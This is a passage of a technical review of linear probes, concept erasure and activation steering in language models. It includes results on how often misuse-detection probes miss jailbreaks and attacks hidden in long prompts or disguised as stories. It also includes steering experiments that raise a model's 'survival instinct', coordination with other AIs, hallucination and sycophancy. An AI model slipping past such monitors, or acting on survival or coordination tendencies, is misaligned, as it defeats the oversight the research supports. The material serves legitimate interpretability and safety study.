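Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of vector using simple, uncontroversial statements. Their datasets included 1,496 statements about cities, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", 354 about Spanish translations, 1,980 saying that one number is larger than another, and 1,980 saying that one is smaller. They sampled countries for the false city statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. Other datasets negated the statements with "not" or joined two of them with "and" or "or", and three came from earlier research.

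The most obvious confound is that true statements tend to be more probable as text. In Llama 2-70B, the correlation between a statement's log probability and its truth was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations, but −0.63 for negated city statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives France a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark also built a control dataset of 10,000 non-factual texts, half ending in the most likely next token and half in the 100th most likely.

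To find where the model stores a statement's truth, they ran it on a prompt that asked whether Toronto is in Canada. They then copied the activations, one position and layer at a time, into a run that asked the same about Chicago. Activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, had a large effect on the answer, and the probes use those from the full stop.

#### Why negated statements separate along another axis

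In the early layers of Llama 2-13B, the axis from false to true statements about cities pointed in the opposite direction from the axis for negated statements. The two axes were at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents truth along one direction, *t*, and something like "these two words are closely associated" along another, *a*. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so closely associated words tend to appear in true plain statements and false negated ones. The mean difference from false to true is therefore roughly *t* + *a* for plain statements and *t* − *a* for negated ones.

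If *t* and *a* are orthogonal, the cosine between these two mean differences is

(|*t*|² − |*a*|²) / (|*t*|² + |*a*|²)

This is −0.6 when *a* is twice as long as *t*, 0 when they are the same length and 0.6 when *a* is half as long. A single truth direction that grows relative to the association direction would therefore produce all three stages. Training on both datasets cancels *a*, for the same reason that balancing affirmations and negations did in the earlier example about grass.

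#### Transfer between datasets

Probes trained on statements and their opposites generalised better. Adding negated city statements to the training data mainly improved accuracy on negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved accuracy on other topics, even though the comparisons have little in common with those topics. In the 13B and 70B models, every method trained on both kinds of comparison classified more than 95% of the translation statements correctly.

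The mean difference was less accurate than logistic regression in the 7B model and about as accurate in the two larger models. Probes trained on the likely and unlikely texts did well on translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the other probes were not simply measuring probability.

#### Changing the model's verdict

The intervention experiment tested whether the model uses these directions. The prompt contained two labelled translation statements and a third for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's vector to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect on the label. A score of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it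 normally labels false ones. Each cell gives the score for logistic regression, then for the mean difference.

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
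| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

On the four datasets of factual statements, the mean difference had the larger effect in all eight comparisons for the 13B model and in six of eight for the 70B model, though most of the 70B gaps were small. The probes had nearly the same accuracy on the translation statements, so accuracy did not predict these effects. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks and Tegmark reported that their best intervention on the original LLaMA-13B shifted its average output for true statements from a 77% probability of TRUE to a 92% probability of FALSE.

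The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference. Each vector was scaled so that, according to its own probe, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. This makes the logistic-regression vector shorter than the mean difference by a factor equal to the cosine of the angle between them. The shorter length could explain some of the logistic-regression vector's weakness.

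The last row is a bigger problem for calling the direction "truth". A mean difference between likely and unlikely texts, which is a poor truth classifier, moved the 13B model's verdicts most of the way from false to true. Marks and Tegmark suspect this happened because true translations are also very probable ones. They could not explain why adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on translations but the interventions weaker. With the statements they used, they also could not separate truth from widespread belief.

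### How general truth directions are

A model might learn one truth direction for many topics because false statements tend to occur together, so detecting one helps to predict what follows (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*). In a set of labelled news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

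In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer on sequences of two facts. Both facts were correct in 99% of sequences and random in the other 1%. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. In a simplified version of the network, the vectors for the predicted and actual attributes partly cancel when the attributes match, which leaves a shorter vector. The normalisation layer then turns this difference in length into a difference that a linear readout can detect. "True" here only means that the attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data.

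#### Layers, harder statements and prompts

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. From layer 4, probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

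A probe can be nearly perfect on held-out data and still have learned the wrong feature if those data contain the same confound as the training data. The truth probes generalised to negated statements in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had earlier described truth as a two-dimensional space, with one direction that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions explain similar amounts of variance at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, but that the reversing direction explains more than the other in earlier layers and progressively less variance in later ones.

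Probes trained on simple facts also failed on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A linear probe could therefore detect truth fairly well on the longer lists, but the one trained on shorter lists could not. For arithmetic, probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

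Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the probes. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost orthogonal, but probes trained on single additions and other one-step sums transferred to simple facts slightly better with the question. Their average AUROC at layer 25 was 1.0 with it and 0.96 without it. The models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Longer statements were also harder, so length may explain some of the failures.

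Even a probe's success on new topics can be misleading if the answers share a format. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and dishonest answers about geography in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The probe perfectly separated honest answers from lies about science and history. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers rather than deception.

#### General and specialised directions

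Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested wider differences in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The probes did no better when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

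A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions both exist, and that a probe's failure to transfer from one kind of data to another does not rule out a general direction. But the joint probe is weak evidence that the model has a single general truth feature. Even if sycophantic and factual lies had unrelated directions, a probe could work on both by adding their separate readouts. Ying and colleagues also consider this explanation.

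They found that the ordinary cosine between two probes' directions is a poor guide to transfer, with an *R*² of 0.56. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data,

(*r*₁·*Σr*₂) / √((*r*₁·*Σr*₁)(*r*₂·*Σr*₂))

predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.98. This expression is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. It is not surprising that a probe transfers well when its readings agree with those of a probe trained on the test domain, but the result is a useful warning. Two readout directions can be nearly orthogonal and still give almost the same readings, so the low cosines that Poulis and colleagues measured do not establish that the model represents truth in two different ways.

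The general direction was also useful only for detection, and a high probe score does not establish that the model uses the direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along specialised directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, by 0.05 in log probability on average, while steering along the general direction worsened it by 0.07.

### Pairs without labels

All these probes need someone to label the statements. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which works without labels. It uses pairs such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green", in which one statement must be true.

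If half of the affirmative statements are true, the mean difference between affirmations and their denials does not recover the truth direction. Averaging the differences cancels that direction and leaves only the direction for "not". But truth still makes the individual differences vary, so one can look for a direction along which they vary a lot.

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to give the two members of a pair probabilities that add up to 1 (consistency) and are not both near ½ (confidence). Schouten and Bloem tested it on the middle layer of Llama 2-7B. It was 99–100% accurate on three of Marks and Tegmark's datasets and 87–93% accurate on two sets of reviews, but it averaged 54–59% on two reasoning datasets, barely better than guessing.

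The consistency goal, the original idea behind the method, did little by itself. On the five datasets where the method worked, probes were 60–70% accurate when trained only for consistency and 81–100% accurate when trained only for confidence. Training for confidence pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most. In well-made pairs, the contrasted feature is usually one of these directions, so the method finds it.

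Schouten and Bloem replaced the training with a direct calculation that finds directions along which the pair differences vary more than the activations do in general. It also ranks these directions, so a researcher can see whether one stands out. Two stood out on COPA, a dataset about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The first was sentiment, because the two choices often differed in how pleasant they were and the method, which uses no labels, could not favour truth over sentiment. The second predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy.

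Schouten and Bloem acknowledge another limitation of the calculation. It gives the same vector for the direction that best separates the pairs and for the step from one member of a pair to the other, although the two should differ when features overlap. In Marks and Tegmark's interventions, contrast-consistent search performed more like logistic regression than like the mean difference. When trained on cities and their negations, it scored 0.31 in the false-to-true intervention on the 13B model, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression and 0.85 for the mean difference.

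### Erasing a feature

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by removing it from the activations and seeing what changes. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a feature if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the feature.

One half of the proof starts from two groups with the same mean. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean, so its average output is the same for both groups. Replacing varied outputs with their average cannot increase a convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises, so guessing that average every time does at least as well as the linear predictor.

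Erasing a feature with two values therefore requires removing the mean difference, not just the best classifier's direction. In the example with truth and formality, projecting out (1, −0.71) still leaves the two groups' means 0.58 apart, and a new classifier could use that gap. Ying and colleagues also repeatedly trained a probe on all their data, projected out its direction and trained another. They obtained five orthogonal directions that could all detect truth, but these need not reflect five underlying directions, because one can produce several such probes.

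Projecting out the mean difference erases truth but damages formality, whose direction changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). Belrose and colleagues derived the eraser that changes the activations least. For a feature with two values, it reduces to

*h* − *δ* × (*r*·(*h* − *μ*)) / (*r*·*δ*)

where *μ* is the overall mean and *r* = *Σ*⁻¹*δ*. The formula uses each vector for the job it suits. It measures the feature with the best readout and then subtracts that amount of the mean difference. In the example, formality's direction becomes (0.56, 0.8), which is almost unchanged. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the simple projection is the special case in which the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in every dimension.

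#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to linear predictors, judged by a convex loss, on data from the same distribution as the data used to build the eraser. A nonlinear probe may still find the feature. For example, suppose the reading is −1 or 1, equally often, for true statements and always 0 for false ones. Both groups then have a mean of 0, but squaring the reading separates them perfectly.

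*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear reading can have an AUROC above ½ when the class means are equal. Suppose 90% of true statements have a reading of 1, the other 10% have −9, and all false statements have 0. Both means are 0, so logistic regression would give the reading zero weight. Yet a true statement outranks a false one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9, and a threshold of ½ would classify 95% of a balanced dataset correctly.

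Equal means overall also do not imply equal means within each subgroup, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats equality within subgroups as a separate requirement. If truth raises a reading in texts about medicine and lowers it equally in texts about law, the overall averages for true and false texts may match, even though a classifier trained on either subject alone would work well. A later layer may also compute the feature again from other information, so Belrose and colleagues also proposed erasing it at every layer in turn.

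### Probes for detecting misuse

AI companies now use probes to catch dangerous requests, because running a probe on activations already computed by the model takes far less computation than having a second model read the text. In deployment, the data differ more from the probes' training data than they do in most experiments.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The training data for the probes in the table included no long prompts and no jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get around a model's safeguards.

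| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reader | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

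The first row clearly shows that a score can be very low even when the information is present. The long prompts surround a request with up to a million tokens of ordinary code, so a 1,000-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only about 0.1% of the average. The second row uses the same kind of linear readout at each token but takes the highest value of a moving average. It detects nearly all of the attacks but also produces many false alarms.

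The chosen probe passes the activations through a small nonlinear network and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It did worse on other changes, missing 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when it read the prompts itself. Using the probe for clear cases and passing the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used probes of this kind in its public Gemini services.

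More recent results are better for probes. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. They individually labelled more than a million passages from conversations in which a model uses tools as harmful or harmless. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text.

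This probe combines activations from several layers nonlinearly and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its accuracy is good evidence that Beam's activations contain information about harm, but not that Beam represents harm as a direction. Language models labeled both the training and test data. If those labels depend partly on something other than harm, such as hacking vocabulary, the probe could learn the same confound and still score well.

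## Steering experiments with difference vectors

If activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, adding *w*ᵢ to the activations of an input that lacks feature *i* gives the vector that the model would have computed if the feature had been present. The later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so the model should behave as it does on the counterfactual input that has the feature. Steering experiments test this prediction. If steering fails, the estimated vector may contain other features, the feature may add a different vector in different contexts, or the behaviour may depend on something else.

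### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) described the standard procedure in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, and applied it to chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It has five steps:

1. Take a multiple-choice question with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Append the letter of the first answer to make the positive prompt, and the letter of the second to make the negative prompt.
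2. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream at the answer letter, in every layer.
3. In each layer, subtract the negative activations from the positive ones and average over hundreds of questions.
4. Test each layer's vector on 50 new questions, at strengths of 1 and −1, and keep the layer with the largest effect. This was layer 13 in the 7B model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.
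5. While the model writes its answer, add the vector, multiplied by the chosen strength, at every token after the user's prompt. A negative strength suppresses the behaviour.

The first three steps follow the subtraction argument closely. The two prompts differ in one token, so the question's content cancels. The letters also cancel if "A" and "B" show the behaviour equally often. The last step goes beyond the argument. The pairs measure how the activations change at an answer letter, and that change may not represent the behaviour at every word of a free-form answer.

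The table gives the average probability that the 13B model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. The prompts in the last two columns instructed the model to show the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
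| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The seventh behaviour was refusal, which other researchers have also steered with difference vectors. For five of the six behaviours in the table, adding the vector made the behaviour more likely and subtracting it made the behaviour less likely. Sycophancy became slightly less likely in both cases, perhaps partly because these results come from layer 13, which was usually not the best layer in this model.

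The vectors also worked on open-ended questions, which is good evidence that they contain more than a preference for one answer letter. GPT-4 rated the 7B model's answers for how strongly they preferred immediate rewards, on a scale up to 10. The average rating was 1.65 without steering, 4.38 with the vector added and 0.20 with it subtracted.

### The sentiment direction

Removing a direction and checking what the model can no longer do is a better test of whether the model uses that direction than adding a vector. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of test on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models.

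One study filled a template for film reviews ("I thought this movie was …, I … it") with either two positive words or two negative ones. The mean difference between activations at positive and negative adjectives gave one estimate of the sentiment direction. Four other methods gave similar estimates, whose cosine similarities with the mean difference ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 in GPT-2-small's first layer.

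One of these methods, distributed alignment search, trains a direction specifically to change the model's output. It takes two texts with opposite sentiment, replaces the component of one text's activation along the direction with the other's, and adjusts the direction to make the swap change the model's answer as much as possible.

Tigges and colleagues then used the same swap to compare all the directions in Pythia-1.4B. On template reviews with new adjectives, swapping along the mean difference closed 74% of the gap in log-odds between the paired texts and flipped 82% of the answers. On 460 pairs of phrases from real reviews, it closed only 28% and flipped 17%. The trained direction closed 110% of the gap on the template reviews and 47% on the real phrases, while a random direction closed almost none.

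The mean difference changed the model's outputs even though it was not optimised to do so, so it had clearly captured something the model uses. But a direction estimated from a few dozen adjectives in one template accounts for only part of the sentiment in real text. Unlike plain addition, a swap also uses the same vector both to measure sentiment and to change it, so any interference in the measurement weakens the result.

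Tigges and colleagues took real reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and deleted the component of the activations along the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over guessing. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. Deleting the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so the model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the comma after it.

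This is strong evidence that the model uses the deleted direction, but that direction came from distributed alignment search, not from the mean difference. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.87 in GPT-2-small, so the result probably applies in part to the mean difference as well.

Tigges and colleagues also found a direction, *v*, for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If *s* is the sentiment direction, we can also describe the same activations with separate directions for positive words, *v* + *s*, and negative words, *v* − *s*. Subtracting activations on neutral text from activations on positive text therefore gives *v* + *s* instead of a multiple of *s*.

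*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the sentiment direction stays the same across different uses of emotional language, which a single template cannot show. It uses pairs that describe the same event with opposite sentiment, and also varies how the text uses that sentiment. The comparison can separate a direction common to all uses from changes specific to some of them.

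### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the approach to character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of two groups of examples, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The procedure is automatic and needs only a written description of the trait. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that appeared during fine-tuning, or monitor the model by measuring its activations along the vector.

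A mean difference is better for subtraction than for monitoring, because it can be a poor readout direction when other features overlap with the trait.

Persona vectors also rely on looser contrasts than vectors built from answer letters. Cheerful and gloomy replies may differ in length, vocabulary and punctuation as well as mood, and the mean difference would include all of these. Whether the differences other than mood count as contamination depends on how the trait is defined, since exclamation marks may be part of what people mean by a cheerful reply.

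If traits contribute additively, adding their vectors should combine the traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes later work that tried this with the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions that includes extraversion and neuroticism. The researchers extracted two vectors for each dimension, one for each end, so they did not have to assume that the introversion vector is the reverse of the extraversion vector.

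*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports how well a plain mean difference steers Big Five traits in three models. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 100, and the comparison included only steering strengths at which the replies remained fluent and relevant.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
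| Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 77.2 | 85.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.7 | 77.2 | 70.4 |

Steering with the mean difference worked in every model, about as well overall as asking the model for the trait. The models were small, so the results may not hold for the much larger ones that companies now deploy.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

The average effect of a steering vector can hide large differences between inputs. A vector added at a middle layer, unlike one added at the last layer, passes through more nonlinear layers, so the same vector can have a large effect on one input and a small or opposite effect on another.

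Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured this variation in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them about an assistant's personality and opinions. They added each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the log-odds of the answer showing the behaviour against the other answer. They defined steerability as the slope of the best-fitting line through these log-odds as strength increases. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

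The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half of the inputs had negative slopes. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with 36 datasets and the Llama model. The average effect was positive, but steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way, and that share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. If the effects were normally distributed, a third of them being negative would imply a standard deviation more than twice the average effect.

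#### Letters and answer words

Some of the variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that "A" and "B" stood for the behaviour equally often, as did "Yes" and "No" where the answers used those words. Even so, a vector often worked better when one particular letter or word stood for the behaviour, and that letter or word differed between datasets.

This could reverse the effect on half of the inputs. Suppose adding the vector raises the log-odds of the behaviour by *s* and also raises the log-odds of "B" against "A" by *b*. The total effect is *s* + *b* when "B" shows the behaviour and *s* − *b* when "A" does. If *b* is larger than *s*, the vector makes the behaviour less likely on every input where "A" shows it. The effects then form two clusters, a pattern that Tan and colleagues saw in some datasets where steering worked poorly.

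They suspect that such vectors contain spurious features. Superposition suggests that the vector could instead be correct, but that the behaviour's direction overlaps with one that later layers use to choose between the letters. Balancing the pairs would remove the spurious features if the letters' contribution is the same in every pair, but it would not remove the overlap. In many datasets, the letters and answer words together explained only a small part of the variation.

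#### Behaviours without a consistent direction

Too little data does not explain the failures. When Braun and colleagues drew different random samples of 200 to 500 examples from the same dataset, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another, even where steering failed.

Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects, and less often had the opposite of the intended effect, in datasets where the individual pair differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better where projecting activations onto the mean difference cleanly separated positive from negative examples. They conclude that steering is unreliable when the model does not represent a behaviour along a consistent direction.

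Low agreement between differences can also come from mismatched pairs, whose differences scatter around a shared direction. This is less likely here than it would be for pairs of free texts, because the two members of each pair contained the same question and differed only in the answer.

Steerability seems to depend more on how the questions define the behaviour than on the model. Tan and colleagues found that largely the same datasets were steerable in Llama and Qwen. Some datasets may steer poorly because a single label, such as "self-awareness", covers several behaviours that the models represent separately. Averaging the differences would then give a vector that is not quite right for any of them.

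Braun and colleagues also built vectors in seven ways, with or without instructions and worked examples. Steering performance was similar across the seven, although the cosine similarities between vectors for the same dataset ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so good performance does not identify a unique direction.

#### New prompts

A practical steering vector has to work under instructions that weren't there when researchers built it. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour being steered, either to the system prompt or to the user's message. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually still worked, but their effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen.

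Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. Braun takes these results to show that vectors generalise best when the model already expresses the behaviour. This is a problem for safety applications, where steering is often meant to produce behaviour the model would not otherwise show.

### Comparison with prompts and sparse autoencoders

Multiple-choice tests do not measure whether steered text is readable or still answers the question. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared methods on free text, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers per model, it used 500 concepts from a published list of sparse autoencoder latents, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

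A language model rated each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporated the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. A zero on any rating makes the score 0, so a method cannot score well by repeating the concept in incoherent text. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

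Prompting was the best steering method, followed by fine-tuning. A direction trained for both detection and steering came close to them, the mean difference did worse, and sparse autoencoders did worse still. The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting concepts in text, where it also beat sparse autoencoders.

The same vector is good for detection and poor for steering, whereas Marks and Tegmark's truth experiments on the 13B model suggested the opposite strengths. The training data offer a partial explanation. For each concept, Wu and colleagues averaged 72 positive and 72 negative examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model to be steered wrote the negative ones in response to a separate sample of instructions. The mean difference therefore includes differences in style between the two models and differences between the two sets of instructions,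 and more examples would not remove them.

Such a confound does less harm in detection, because many of the positive and negative test texts differ in the same way. It cannot account for all of the detection score, since the test also included texts that use a related word in a different sense, and a language model wrote these on request too. Steering, however, adds the confound to every reply. AxBench fairly tests a mean difference computed from easily collected, unmatched data, but not the vector that well-matched pairs would give.

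#### Results since AxBench

Sparse autoencoders have since done better on the same benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose latents and describe what they do. Sparse autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Much of the earlier gap was therefore due to picking the wrong latent for a concept or relying on a wrong description of the latent. However, using labelled data removes part of the original appeal of sparse autoencoders, which was that they need no labelled examples.

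Prompting still leads on AxBench's concepts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports scores on Gemma-2-9B of 1.03 for prompting, 0.48 for a plain mean difference, and 0.17 for the unsteered model. The order was the same for Llama and Qwen. On truthfulness, however, the mean difference scored 84.8 in Gemma, while prompting scored 71.9, below the unsteered model's 79.5. Prompting is therefore very effective at making a model mention a particular subject, but it doesn't always work well for changing a disposition.

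### Predicting which vectors will work

Since steerability depends so much on the dataset, it would help to predict it before running any steering tests. In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai looked for statistics that can do this, using two models each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built vectors by contrastive activation addition for 38 multiple-choice datasets, 26 on personality, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. They used half of each dataset to compute the vector and its statistics, and the other half to measure steerability with Tan and colleagues' slope.

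The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |*δ*|² / (*V*⁺ + *V*⁻)

Here *δ* is the mean difference, and *V*⁺ and *V*⁻ are the total variances within the positive and negative groups, summed over all dimensions. If *δ* has length 2 and each group has a total variance of 10, the ratio is 4/20 = 0.2.

Across all models, datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of about 0.76 with steerability, explaining 58% of the variance. In single models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Removing average differences between datasets or between layers lowered the overall correlation only to 0.74 in either case. The agreement between pair differences, which Braun and colleagues had studied, predicted steerability almost as well as the ratio. The number of dimensions over which the differences spread was a poor predictor.

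#### A test with known directions

To find out what the ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from known, overlapping directions. The layers had 512 to 5,120 dimensions and up to 100 times as many features as dimensions. A target feature was stronger on average in the positive examples than in the negative ones. Between 20 and 120 randomly chosen background features were also active in each example. In each of 6,000 runs, Bhattarai and Alhanai computed a difference vector from 400 pairs.

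| Property of the artificial data | Rank correlation with SNR |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the difference vector and the true direction | 0.91 |
| Number of active background features | −0.33 |
| Largest overlap between feature directions | −0.01 |

The cancellation argument predicts the result in the last row, because background features occur equally often on both sides. Having more of them active adds random noise to the estimate, which explains the second row.

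The high correlation in the first row also follows from simple statistics. With *n* examples per group, the random error in *δ* has an expected squared length of (*V*⁺ + *V*⁻)/*n*. The rest of |*δ*|² comes from the true direction, so

cosine² ≈ 1 − 1/(*n* × SNR)

With 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.005 gives a cosine of about 0.71, and a ratio of 0.05 gives 0.97. So in this experiment, the ratio tracks how clearly a vector stands out from sampling noise.

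#### What the correlation establishes

The result on real models suggests that a dataset with a low ratio is unlikely to give an effective vector, so the ratio is a useful warning sign. The result is weaker evidence for Bhattarai and Alhanai's preferred explanation, that vectors steer well because they match the true feature direction. With 500 pairs and a ratio of 0.1, the formula gives a cosine of 0.99, so sampling error can explain little of the difference between datasets. The high cosines between Braun and colleagues' resampled vectors also suggest that sampling error is small in this kind of data.

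Part of the correlation may come from the length of the vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai added each vector at its natural length, and a longer vector usually moves the log-odds further at the same strength. The ratio also increases with length. But on the personality datasets, they found that the full ratio predicted steerability better than its numerator |*δ*|² alone in five of the six models, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

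The lack of confounds in the artificial data is a more serious limitation. Suppose every positive example also contained an unwanted feature with a direction orthogonal to the target's and an equally large effect. Without sampling error, |*δ*|² would double and the ratio would roughly double, while the cosine between *δ* and the target's direction would fall from 1 to 0.71. A vector with a high ratio can therefore still steer the model toward an unwanted feature.

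Bhattarai and Alhanai also point out that an unknown third factor could cause both separation and steerability, and that they did not test whether the steered models still produce fluent text.

### Building better contrasts

Two methods from 2026 try to keep unwanted features out of the vector. One improves the pairs, and the other corrects the vector afterwards.

#### Automatic pairs

A language model writes Wang and colleagues' lists of clues, such as those for "bank" and "treasury", and automatic filters discard poor pairs. One filter trains a probe to tell the positive lists from the negative ones and discards a pair if the probe's AUROC is below 0.70, on the reasoning that a mean difference is unlikely to be useful if a linear classifier cannot separate the two sides.

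The steering experiments used vectors for 15 target words in Llama-3.1-8B, which was asked to complete sentences. A language model rated the shift towards the target word from 0 to 2. For instance, the vector from "treasury" to "bank" should make the model complete "The government moved public reserves to the" with a bank. Sentences that suggested the original word, like this one, scored 0.66, and those that already suggested the target scored 1.28. Unrelated sentences scored 0.18, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, rose by only 0.08 on them.

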